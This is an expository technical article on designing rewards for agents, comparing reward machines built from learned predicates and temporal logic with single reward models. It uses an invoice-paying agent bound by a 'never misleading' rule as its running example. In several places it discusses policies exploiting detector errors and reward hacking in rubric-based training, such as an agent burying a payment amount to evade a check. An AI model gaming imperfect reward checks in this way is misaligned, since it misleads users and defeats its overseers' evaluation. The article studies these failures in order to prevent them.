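# Temporal Structure with Learned Predicates versus a Single Learned Reward Model

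## Two ways to build a reward for behaviour that unfolds over time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model that can call software tools, improves by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to maximize the total reward. The results depend heavily on how engineers define the reward. A few lines of code are enough for a board game. For much of the work people would like agents to do, nobody can write that code directly, so engineers build the reward partly out of learned models.

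One option is a *single reward model*, a learned model that scores a whole response or record of behaviour. Developers usually train it on examples that people have compared or rated. It exposes no intermediate judgements.

The other option uses several small learned models, each of which detects whether a particular condition holds at a given moment, such as whether the manager has just approved this invoice. An explicit rule about order and timing then computes the reward from their outputs. Both designs contain learned parts, but this one keeps more of the judgement in a rule that a person can read, rather than in learned weights.

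### Why the present state is not enough

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, ties each reward to the current state, the action and the next state. Many tasks do not fit this model. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy example, a grid of 12 by 9 cells in which the agent earns 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. An agent that starts at (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and walks down two cells to the office at (4, 4) earns 1. An agent that walks straight down from (4, 6) makes the same last move into the office but earns nothing, because it has not visited the coffee machine. Researchers call rewards that depend on history in this way non-Markovian.

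Language-model agents raise the same difficulty. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes two runs of an agent answering a question about a code repository. In one run the agent searches, opens a file and runs a text search before it answers. In the other it gives the identical answer from memory. A reward based only on the final answer gives both runs the same score, though in some settings following the right procedure is part of being correct. For example, a clinical triage agent that skips a required contraindication check has made a mistake even if its recommendation is sound.

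One can always make a non-Markovian reward Markovian by adding information about the past to the state, such as a bit that records whether the agent has coffee. The practical problem is deciding what information to add, which requires a vocabulary for describing the past.

### Predicates, labels and temporal operators

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that an agent produces in one episode, and a *history* is the part of a trajectory up to some moment. A *predicate*, which much of the literature calls a proposition, is a statement that is either true or false at a given moment in a trajectory, such as "the drawer is closed". The *vocabulary*, P, is the set of predicates that a specification may use.

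The *labelling function* connects these words to the world. It is commonly a map L : S × A × S → 2^P, which takes a state, an action and the next state and returns the subset of the vocabulary that holds. On the successful coffee walk, the labels are nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing and office, in that order. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) let the function take the entire history as input, because a single output from a language model often gives only a partial view of the facts that matter. A *detector* is a learned model that estimates whether one predicate holds, and a labelling function with learned predicates consists of detectors.

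Temporal logic is a formal language for specifying the order in which such labels hold and for how long. The most common version, linear temporal logic, goes back to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic is now the dominant specification language for verifying language-model agents. Three operators matter here. "Always φ", written □φ, holds when φ is true now and at every later step. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, holds when φ is true now or at some later step. "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, holds when ψ becomes true at some step and φ is true at every step before it. Until is the basic operator, since ◇φ abbreviates "true until φ" and □φ abbreviates ¬◇¬φ.

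The operators can be combined to write the office rule that every valid invoice must eventually be paid as □(invoice → ◇paid). The rule holds whether the payment follows at once or, as Alamdari and colleagues point out, months later. Such timing complicates a reward because a violation of "always" can be detected immediately, but an "eventually" can't be shown to have failed until the episode ends. Reward designers therefore tend to use a version of the logic for finite sequences, in which every formula is either true or false once the episode ends.

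### The reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads labels step by step and emits rewards. Their aim was faster learning. Somebody has to program the reward function anyway, they argued, so the agent may as well see its structure and use it to break the task into stages. The original definition had no terminal states; a later paper from the same group, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, added them. In the form that Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, use, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, P, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

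- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F, a subset of U, contains the terminal states, where the task ends.
- P is the vocabulary of predicates.
- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U is the transition function, which gives the next machine state from the present one and the current label.
- δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ is the reward function, which gives a number from the same two inputs.

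At each step, the labelling function produces a label, and the machine emits the reward that δᵣ assigns to its current state and that label, then moves to its next state. The machine state keeps a record of the past, so when a policy takes both the environment state and the machine state as input, the reward is Markovian again and ordinary learning algorithms apply.

Alechina and Logan explain in their course slides, *Lecture 2*, that any formula of finite-sequence temporal logic can be converted into an automaton and then into a reward machine, though in the worst case the machine's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A reward machine's memory is finite, so it can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. It cannot, for example, keep an unbounded count of how often something has happened.

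### An office agent with two rules

An agent handles invoices for a user. It must not send a payment before a manager approves it, and it must never mislead the user. Four predicates are enough: *approved* (the manager signs off at this step), *paid* (the agent sends the payment), *closed* (the agent sends its final report and ends the case) and *misleading* (something the agent tells the user at this step misleads them). At most one of the first three holds at any step.

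The payment rule is

(¬paid) W approved

and the honesty rule is

□¬misleading.

W is "weak until", so φ W ψ means that φ holds either for ever or until ψ. Both formulas follow standard templates in *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of common specifications. The weak form is needed because the ordinary until would count an episode as a violation if the manager never approved, even though the agent rightly paid nothing. However, a single approval satisfies the formula permanently, so it would allow any number of later payments. The example therefore assumes one invoice per episode. *MENTOR* (2026), a framework for checking the tool calls of language-model agents, handles multiple items by giving each rule a parameter for the item it concerns. Here, that would mean a separate copy of the payment rule for every invoice.

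The machine has five states: *waiting*, where it starts, *cleared*, *settled*, and two terminal states, *done* and *failed*. From *waiting*, approval leads to *cleared* and a payment leads to *failed*. From *cleared*, a payment leads to *settled*. Closing the case leads to *done* from any non-terminal state, but earns +1 only from *settled*. Whenever *misleading* holds, the machine goes to *failed*, whatever else is true at that step. Every move into *failed* earns −1, and all other moves earn 0. If a label matches none of these conditions, the machine stays where it is. The +1 is there because an agent that does nothing breaks neither rule.

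Here is a four-step trajectory.

| Step | What happens | Label | Machine | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asks the manager to approve the invoice | none | stays in *waiting* | 0 |
| 2 | The manager approves | approved | *waiting* to *cleared* | 0 |
| 3 | The agent sends the payment | paid | *cleared* to *settled* | 0 |
| 4 | The agent reports to the user and closes the case | closed | *settled* to *done* | +1 |

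If steps 2 and 3 are swapped, the machine reaches *failed* at the second step with a reward of −1, and the reason is clear without reading what the agent wrote.

In another variation, the order is the original one and only the report changes. The agent writes that the invoice is settled, which is true, but omits that the amount was twice what the user expected. If that misleads the user, the label at step 4 is {closed, misleading} and the reward is −1 instead of +1. The tool calls are the same in both versions, so the difference in reward depends entirely on how one detector labels one message.

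### How much each rule leaves to its predicates

The payment rule is mostly about order, and its predicates are easy. *MENTOR* ties each predicate to a named tool and a Boolean test, and *paid* could work the same way, holding when the log contains a successful payment call for this invoice. Even easy predicates can need some care. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalises a shop's rule that refunds must go back to the original payment method or to a gift card. The history of tool calls may not show how the customer paid, so the paper adds a predicate that checks the shop's records, a lookup with a definite answer.

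The honesty rule, by contrast, has one predicate, *misleading*, and one temporal operator, "never", which a machine can represent with two states, "fine so far" and "failed". The operator contributes almost nothing to the rule. The definition of *misleading* determines whether an omission counts, how much the user's prior beliefs matter, and whether a vague sentence is worse than a wrong one.

If the labelling function can see the whole history, any requirement R, not just honesty, can be written as □¬violates_R, with all of its structure moved into the detector. Alamdari and colleagues count reward models among the possible labelling functions. When the detector holds all the structure, the two designs are nearly the same, so the choice between them is a matter of degree. This also gives critics grounds to argue that learned labels only move the specification problem elsewhere.

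The formal reason to add a predicate like *misleading* is Parac and colleagues' condition that a labelling function's labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. If two histories deserve different rewards but produce the same sequence of labels and end in the same state, no machine that reads those labels can reward both correctly, whatever its transitions, so the vocabulary needs more predicates.

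*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring running systems, gives small examples of how this happens. An observer watches a system in which a hidden error may occur. In one version, a visible symptom appears two steps after the error and persists forever, so the observer can infer what went wrong. In another, everything looks normal after the error, and a faulty run produces exactly the same observations as a healthy one, so no formula over the visible events can separate the two. Adding the predicate "an error occurred" to the vocabulary lets a short formula, "always not error", separate them, but the labeller then needs information that the visible events do not carry. In the office example, a detector for *misleading* can at least compare the text of the report with the invoice, which gives it more information than the sequence "approved, paid, closed"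 alone.

Some requirements are harder still because they concern more than a single run. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives the example of a robot crossing a grid. One route shows whether the robot reached its target, but showing that the route was the shortest possible requires comparing it with the others. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. Requirements about what an observer knows are also hyperproperties. In the standard definition, which *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) uses, an observer knows a fact if it holds in every run that looks the same to that observer. Ordinary linear temporal logic describes one run at a time and cannot express this, so *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) proposed richer logics that can. Elkoussy and Perez list hyperproperties among the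 things their rule language does not cover. Misleading a user is at least closely related, since it depends on what the user could reasonably conclude from what they were shown, and therefore on how things would have looked to them if the facts had been different.

Logicians' standard way around this obstacle is to treat each outermost statement about knowledge as a plain predicate, which turns the formula into ordinary temporal logic. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) and *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) both do this. Adding *misleading* to the office agent's vocabulary is an informal version of the same step. In the formal work, however, the label is calculated from a complete model of the system. Bollig proves that, given such a model, one can construct an automaton that reads only the observations and marks exactly the points at which the observer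 knows the fact in question. Nobody has a complete model of an office and the people in it, so the detector for *misleading* has to learn from examples, and whether it is right is an empirical question.

### The assumption of a perfect labeller

Early work on reward machines did not have to face that question. Toro Icarte and colleagues described the vocabulary as a set of events that "the agent can detect", which is harmless in a grid world, where the labelling function only has to look up which cell the agent occupies. But Li and colleagues observe that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages have also relied on hand-built labelling functions that draw on the simulator. Six years after the original paper, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, believed their framework was the first deep-learning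 framework for reward machines with broad support for imperfect detection. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, still describe the labelling function as an oracle that engineers must construct by hand for each environment, and propose replacing it with a vision-language model, which makes errors.

Formal guarantees depend on the same assumption. Alamdari and colleagues prove that when their monitor reports a violation, no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule. The theorem requires a perfect labelling function, one that never assigns a wrong predicate and never misses a relevant one. A well-kept log comes close to that for *paid* and *approved*. No such labeller exists for *misleading*, so the guarantee covers the payment rule but not the honesty rule.

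## The objection that learned labels only move the specification problem

A critic can accept that temporal logic is exact and still doubt that it helps with a rule like □¬misleading ("never misleading"), because one learned detector determines the outcome. The relocation objection generalises this doubt. It holds that richer learned labels move the specification problem into the labeller without making it smaller. The strongest form of the argument has four premises.

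1. Developers turn to learned rewards for requirements that nobody can write as code over events a program can check directly.
2. A formula or reward machine receives only labels. If a wrong label changes the machine's path, the reward is wrong, however carefully someone wrote the formula.
3. To express such a requirement, the vocabulary must therefore include at least one predicate that carries the part nobody could write down.
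4. Developers can define that predicate only through examples and human judgements, as they would for a single reward model, and they have no independent specification to check the detector against.

If all four hold, the unwritten part of the requirement has only moved from a reward model to a detector. The formula then offers no advantage over a single reward model on this hard part, but that does not imply that a single reward model is better.

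### A two-state machine for any requirement

The two-state machine used for the honesty rule also works for any requirement R on histories, which supports the argument. Let v be a predicate that is true exactly when the history breaks R. The machine stays in *fine* with reward 0 while v is false, and moves to *failed* with reward −1 the first time v is true. The matching formula is □¬v. If R is an "eventually" requirement, v can become true only at the last step.

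Replacing R with a different requirement, such as one about courtesy or medical accuracy, changes neither the formula □¬v nor the machine's states and transitions. The formula and the machine therefore contain no information about R. All of that information is in the definition of v, which the construction assumes is already given.

The objection's only technical condition is that labels may depend on the history, as they do for Alamdari and colleagues and in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026). Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, go further by allowing any predicate on the trajectory so far as a transition condition and any function from trajectories to numbers as a reward. Under that definition, a machine with one state and one self-loop can output the score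 of any reward model, so any single reward model already counts as a reward machine. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, noticed that, given suitable reward functions, Zhou and Li do not, in theory, need the machine. Krug and Neider were criticizing the definition as over-complicated, but a critic could use their observation to prove the objection.

Zhou and Li had a practical reason for the generality. In one of their grid tasks, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and pick up an object. Agents trained on an ordinary reward machine with hand-set rewards made no progress in five million steps. They did better once the machine could count events, such as how often the agent had opened a door before finding the key. A counter also depends on the history, but anyone can check it, whereas v could be anything.

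"Always not misleading" is the two-state construction with a more suggestive name for v. To test how much such a name contributes, the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised programmers to replace it with a meaningless one, such as G1073, and see whether they still admired the program. His advice comes from a 1976 paper quoted in *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's records "wishful mnemonics" as the term for the mistake of relying on suggestive names. After renaming, the honesty rule is □¬G1073, from which a reader can learn only that something must never happen. The payment rule becomes (¬G1) W G2, which still permits some orders of events and forbids others.

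*Visual Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, 2023) reports a small experiment that shows how far structure of that kind can determine what the symbols mean. It treats the link between images and symbols as part of the specification. In its grid world, an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order and then reach a door, always avoiding lava. The researchers gave a neural network the task's finite-state machine and 40 episodes of images with rewards, but no labels for the symbols. The network could score whole sequences accurately while mistaking gems for pickaxes, because no reward depends on telling them apart. The machine still supplied useful information about the other symbols. A two-state machine supplies no such information, because its rewards reveal only when v first became true. Learning v from those rewards is therefore the same as training one model to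 predict failure from whole histories.

### Who makes the argument

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in this form. The closest statement comes from a dispute about "guaranteed safe" AI, a proposal to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing library replies that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world. The talk is about world models, but the point also applies to learned labels, because a labelling function also connects symbols to reality.

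*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues more generally that proofs apply to symbol systems and not to the world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to rule out internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, for example, but the result did not cover the landing itself. The essay also discusses a case similar to the honesty rule, misinformation, which is hard to define because true statements and authentic photographs can mislead people when taken out of context.

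Specialists in formal methods have acknowledged a similar problem with perception. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask what the specification could be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They call writing such specifications "hard, perhaps even impossible" when the task resembles a Turing test. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, makes the same judgement about perception in general. Seshia and his co-authors propose specifying the behaviour of the entire system instead. For example, a car must keep a minimum distance from every object, whatever its vision module outputs. This works because engineers can measure distance without the vision module. The same approach fails for honesty because the end-to-end property, that the agent did not mislead the user, is the predicate that lacked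 a specification in the first place.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this the symbol grounding problem, a term the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced in 1990 for the question of how symbols become connected to the things they stand for. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) start from this problem in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* and call faithful evaluation of propositions "unrealistic in many real-world settings".

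Proponents of structured rewards also concede much of this objection. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues chose a formal language partly to reduce misunderstandings between people and agents, yet they write that "ambiguity in the propositions themselves remains a concern". Others use rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. A language model judges each criterion separately, and a formula combines the judgments into one reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) find rubrics attractive because people can read and control them, but say the added structure "does not remove the core problem", because the reward is still a stand-in for what people want. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which advocates expert-written rubrics, warns that ambiguous criteria can turn the judge into "a source of noise rather than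 signal".

### Three claims inside the objection

Someone who says that logic only moves the specification problem may mean that nobody has verified the detectors, that the vocabulary omits something important, or that exact logic makes inexact inputs look more reliable than they are. Critics often fail to distinguish these claims, although each needs different evidence.

#### Unverified detectors

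One can test a detector by comparing its labels with independent human labels on a sample of moments. The sample should include trajectories from the trained policy, because training can lead the policy to exploit the detector's mistakes. A high error rate on those trajectories confirms the claim for that predicate, and a low one counts against it. Mahmoud and colleagues isolate this kind of failure by keeping the prompts, responses, criteria and weights fixed and changing only the judge, so any difference in reward must come from the judging. Their reference is a panel of three stronger language models, which they do not call ground truth.

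*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) answers that a rubric's quality is established by validation, not assumed. For its task, rewriting search queries, the paper compares the rubric with experts' rankings before using it as a reward. During training, answer quality, as scored by separate judges from other model families, rose along with the reward. This is good evidence for one rubric on one task. It doesn't prove the rubric correct, but nobody has proved a single reward model of answer quality correct either, so a critic who demands proof is asking for something neither design has.

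Sometimes engineers can remove the learned detector altogether. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, replace yes-or-no symbols with explicit formulas over the environment's variables. For a warehouse robot, "at the right object" becomes

(x − xₒ)² + (y − yₒ)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10,

where (x, y) is the robot's position, (xₒ, yₒ) the object's, r a distance threshold and i the object's identifier. A standard solver evaluates the formula, with no separate labeller to trust. Krug and Neider likewise let their machine's transition conditions read the environment's state directly. These methods work well for positions, weights and identifiers. They do not help with *misleading*, since nobody knows how to write the corresponding formula over the words of a message.

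#### A vocabulary that omits what matters

Even perfect detectors would not fix an incomplete vocabulary. Parac and colleagues require labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward, so a single pair of trajectories with the same labels but different rewards is enough to confirm an omission. Showing that nothing is missing is harder, because such a pair may exist even if a search fails to find one.

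Rules about honesty are likely to have omissions because, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, it is much harder to list every way an answer can mislead than to list the facts it should contain. In the rubrics they analysed, criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for truth or for the absence of something unwanted carried 8.6%.

The way criteria are written may add to the problem. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs its rubric-writing model to produce criteria that a judge can assess independently of one another. This probably favours qualities visible in isolation over those that depend on the whole response. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* reports that the usual advice to test one thing per criterion degrades the signal when writers apply it literally, and recommends testing the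 smallest *meaningful* unit instead.

Young makes the broadest version of the claim in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*. Young argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete, whether it is given through rules or data. If the argument is right, it also counts against a single reward model and gives no reason to prefer either design.

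Avoiding an omission often means relying on an unreliable detector, and vice versa. The two-state construction cannot omit anything, because v is by definition true exactly when the agent breaks the requirement, so all its risk lies in the detector. Suppose the office's engineers instead replace *misleading* with *amount_stated*, which holds when the final report includes the sum paid. A text search can check that almost perfectly. But an agent could put the sum in the last line of a long report, under a heading that suggests a routine fee, and earn the same label as an agent that states it plainly at the top. The new label is easy to detect, but it doesn't capture whether the report is misleading. The objection is strongest where every available vocabulary is either incomplete or dependent on an unreliable detector.

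#### Unearned confidence

The third claim is mainly about how people read formulas. A formula looks rigorous, and readers may extend that impression to labels that don't deserve it. Olivieri and colleagues, who favour logical rewards, say that treating the labelling function as a black box "undermines the interpretability of the logical formulas". The critics above argue from examples, but an experiment could test how much this matters in practice. Researchers would show one group of reviewers the formula and its labels, show another group only a score, and ask both how likely the reward is to be correct. The claim is right if the first group is more overconfident, and wrong if that group catches more errors and its confidence matches its accuracy.

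The problem can also arise mechanically, when software converts a probability into a yes or a no. Suppose a detector gives a 45% probability that the office agent's report is misleading, and the threshold is 50%. The label is then "not misleading", and the agent earns +1, as it would for a report with a probability of 1%. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li et al.) describes a car that can see only forwards and must not cross a junction on red. If the light is green more often than red, a detector that always picks the more likely answer will assume green whenever the car reverses across, so the agent has an incentive to reverse through the junction whatever the light shows. Designers can avoid this failure by keeping the probabilities, so it counts against careless conversion rather than temporal rules themselves.

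### How much the formula decides

The obvious reply is that the two-state construction shows only that designers *can* move the entire specification problem into one predicate, not that they always do. Programmers can likewise put any program inside a single function, but that doesn't make program structure useless. In the office's payment rule, for example, a log supplies *approved* and *paid*, and the formula determines the verdict without any learned judgement.

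A critic can answer that nobody needed help with the payment rule, since ordinary code could enforce it. That is largely fair. The interesting cases are requirements that mix order with judgement. Suppose the office allows its agent to correct a misleading statement, provided it does so before closing the case:

□(misleading → (¬closed W corrected)).

The objection is right about *misleading* and *corrected*, which both need learned detectors, but it is wrong about the deadline, which the formula adds and neither detector contains.

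Designers can also choose a narrower requirement. One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* complains that the essay attacks the idea of proving arbitrary DNA safe, when the proposal it criticises included the narrower goal of building machines that provably cannot synthesise certain pathogens. That goal is far easier to specify, but whether it is enough depends on what it leaves out, which is again the question about vocabulary.

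This suggests treating relocation as a quantity and measuring how much of the requirement is still undecided once one knows the easy predicates, meaning those that a record or a calculation can settle. Let Y be the verdict of people who examine a trajectory in full, and let E be its easy labels. A natural measure is

H(Y | E) / H(Y),

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and H(Y | E) is the average uncertainty about the verdict that remains after seeing E. The ratio is 0 if the easy labels settle everything and 1 if they settle nothing. It is 0 for the payment rule, and 1 for the honesty rule if the log gives no clue about whether the agent misled anyone.

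Suppose the office requires an approved payment, a closed case and no misleading statements, and it collects 1,000 episodes. The log alone shows a failure in 300 of them. The other 700 have clean logs, but reviewers find that the agent misled the user in 70. Checking the logs reduces the average uncertainty about whether an episode passes from about 0.95 bits to about 0.33. The payment and case predicates therefore remove nearly two thirds of the uncertainty, but a detector must still decide whether the agent misled the user in 700 episodes.

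The same calculation can show whether the vocabulary is missing something. If careful people fill in every label, any remaining uncertainty comes from the vocabulary rather than the detectors. The measure requires reviewers' verdicts on a sample of episodes but no written definition of honesty. Reviewers' mistakes and disagreements will affect the result.

Training changes the ratio. Suppose the office agent learns to avoid every payment failure, so all 1,000 logs are clean, but it still misleads some users. The logs then no longer help separate good episodes from bad ones, so every remaining difference in reward depends on the detector for *misleading*, and the ratio rises to 1. A measurement from before training would therefore understate how much the design relies on that detector. The payment rule is still useful, because without it the agent might drift back to paying early.

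## The case for small detectors joined by explicit temporal rules

Proponents of structured rewards can accept that a learned detector has to decide whether a message misleads anyone. They argue that if the learned parts are small, have names and feed an explicit rule, developers can read the rule, test each detector alone, reuse the detectors in other tasks, and trace a bad reward to the part that caused it. *ARM-FM* (Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model to write reward machines from a description of the task, calls such machines "inherently more structured and verifiable than monolithic reward functions".

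### Reading and editing the rule

People can also read the structure that Toro Icarte and colleagues exposed to help the agent learn. Reading the five-state machine for the office agent, for example, shows that a second payment in *settled* matches none of the listed conditions. The machine therefore stays in *settled*, and an agent that pays the same invoice twice still earns +1 when it closes the case. Adding a transition from *settled* to *failed* on *paid* fixes this without retraining any detector. A single reward model might have the same fault, but engineers couldn't find it by reading the weights. They would have to test specifically for double payments and then correct the fault with new training examples.

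Requirements also change, so it helps to have rules that developers can edit. At OpenAI, some annotators who ranked replies to requests about self-harm preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which does not help users in other countries. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that correcting a reward model trained on such preferences often means collecting new labels. They instead split the policy into yes-or-no propositions about a reply, such as whether it contains a short apology or judgemental language. A language model estimates the probability of each proposition, and written rules define which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable. To change the policy, developers edit the propositions or the rules and refit a small set of weights on synthetic examples. Mu and colleagues add the resulting reward to the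 score of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness, so the design is a hybrid. It also scores one reply at a time, so its rules do not cover the order of events.

A readable rule does not make its detectors readable. When Parac and colleagues call reward machines interpretable, they mean the machines' structure. Castanver and colleagues report that their generated machines are easy to interpret and modify, but this is their impression, not a measurement of how well other people read them.

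### Testing a detector by itself

A detector answers a narrow question, so people can check its answers. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 replies by hand and compared the labels with the output of four graders of different sizes. Mean accuracy was 43.8% for the smallest and 93.6% for the largest. Developers can use such a test to choose a grader before they train a policy. The 93.6% is probably slightly too high, since the team had tuned the grader's prompts on the same 518 replies.

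Narrow questions may also be easier to answer. Mu and colleagues observed that language models classify single features more accurately than they rate whole replies against a long policy. One explanation, from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), is that a judge asked a compound question, such as whether a coding agent's trajectory is correct, often bases its answer on the most prominent factor. The paper splits correctness into three questions, about the task's requirements, the output format and signs of errors in the logs. Each question alone gives 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and averaging all three gives 78.3%. The gain is modest, and part of it may come simply from averaging several noisy judgements.

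Testers can check some detectors without human labels. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audits programs that check a model's answers against a known correct answer. It rewrites the correct answer, sometimes preserving its meaning and sometimes changing it, so a checker is certainly wrong if it rejects a rewrite that preserves the meaning or accepts one that changes it. This produced 307,420 verdicts on four checkers. An office could similarly test its *misleading* detector by replacing the amount in an honest report with a false one. Subtle omissions would be harder to generate, because someone would first have to decide which omissions mislead.

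The strongest form of the testing claim is that a detector's test results can be turned into results for the whole system. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a detector reports each class for each true class. They combine it with a model of the controller to build a Markov chain, in which the probability of each move is the probability that the detector reports the labels that would cause it. Standard software then computes the probability that the system satisfies a temporal formula.

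In their example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The detector recognises the pedestrian in 10 looks out of 15, reports some other object in 2 and reports an empty sidewalk in 3. A car that starts at its top speed can stop in time only if it never reports an empty sidewalk in its first nine looks and then recognises the pedestrian in the tenth. The probability is

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09.

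With a detector that is right two times in three, the car stops about one time in eleven (the paper prints 0.895, a misplaced decimal point), which would be hard to guess from the detector's accuracy alone. If a reward machine replaced the controller, the same method could give the probability that an episode earns the right reward.

The calculation treats errors on successive looks as independent, which is doubtful when a camera keeps filming the same person. It also needs a confusion matrix that fits the conditions of use. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, studied a network that estimates an aircraft's heading on a taxiway. It was right on 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones, so a single matrix for all images would describe neither condition well. They therefore built a matrix for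 each condition and derived bounds that hold for any order of conditions. The problem is harder for a reward designer, because the policy changes during training and produces behaviour that no earlier test covered.

Test results can also improve the reward directly. Parac and Ardon estimate each proposition's true-positive and false-positive rates by comparing predicted labels with true ones. Their system uses these rates to maintain a probability for each machine state, so an unreliable label affects the reward less than a reliable one.

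### Using detectors again

A detector for *paid* does not check for approval, so engineers can reuse it in a rule about refunds or monthly budgets. A single reward model trained on the payment task has no obvious part to reuse.

Li and colleagues build their method on this idea. People label each moment of a fixed set of trajectories with the predicates that hold, and any standard classifier can learn to reproduce the labels. The agent can then compute its own rewards for any reward machine that uses those predicates, with no further labels. Their grid world has five predicates: red, green, blue, triangle and circle. Visiting three different ones in a set order gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 tasks, and combining predicates gives more, such as reaching a blue object that is not a triangle. They expected that learning the predicates first would need less data than learning to match whole task descriptions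 with behaviour, and they tested this in the grid world and on a simulated robot.

A detector is easiest to reuse when it does not need the history. Parac and Ardon let the machine keep track of progress while a vision-language model looks at one image at a time. They had reason to avoid showing the model whole sequences, since such models may score an image higher merely because it comes later. The two-state construction is at the opposite extreme, because its predicate v contains a whole requirement and can be reused only where that same requirement comes up again.

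Rules that share a detector also share its faults. If the *misleading* detector misses a certain kind of omission, every rule that uses it will miss that omission too, though fixing the detector once improves all of them.

### Tracing a fault

When the office machine emits −1, its sequence of states shows the step and the predicate responsible, and a reviewer can go straight to one message. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), which describes a method for building test tasks for language-model agents, uses the same idea without temporal order. The reward is the product of K named criteria,

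R = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_K,

where each v is 0 or 1, so a reward of 0 always comes with the name of at least one failed criterion. The price is that rewards become rare. An agent that passes each of ten criteria 80% of the time, independently, earns a reward in only about 11% of attempts. All the pass rates in the paper come from exact program checks. With learned detectors, a named criterion would show where to look, but not whether the agent or the detector had made the mistake.

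Experience with chains of learned components suggests caution. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, examined a system that captions images in three stages: one component lists words for the image's contents, another composes sentences from those words, and a third picks the best sentence. The system captioned one image "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the image contained no blender. The first component had listed the blender with low confidence, the second had written an implausible sentence, and the third had chosen it. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) uses this example to argue that such components have no clear responsibilities, so it is hard to blame any one of them for an error.

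Nushi and colleagues addressed this by having people correct one component's output, then rerunning the rest of the system to see whether the caption improved. Correcting the first, second and third components improved the results by 18%, 3% and 27%. The system's designers had expected the first component to matter more than the third. Some corrections made the results worse. After people removed a wrongly detected computer from one word list, the system then described a teddy bear with glasses as a person, because its language component gave a bear with glasses a low probability.

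A reward machine should be relatively easy to diagnose, because its detectors usually work side by side, each on the original evidence, and its transitions do exactly what the designer wrote. A reviewer can replace one label with a human one and rerun the machine with very little effort. But two errors can still cancel. For example, a rule might require the agent to correct a misleading statement before closing the case. If one detector wrongly marks a harmless sentence as misleading and another wrongly marks a later sentence as a correction, the verdict is right by luck, and repairing only the second detector would make it wrong.

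### When several checks must fail together

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) gives a more quantitative argument for modular design in autonomous driving. It compares one network, trained to turn sensor data directly into driving commands, with a system of modules that each have a clear meaning. The argument concerns driving failures, but it applies equally if a "failure" is a wrong reward.

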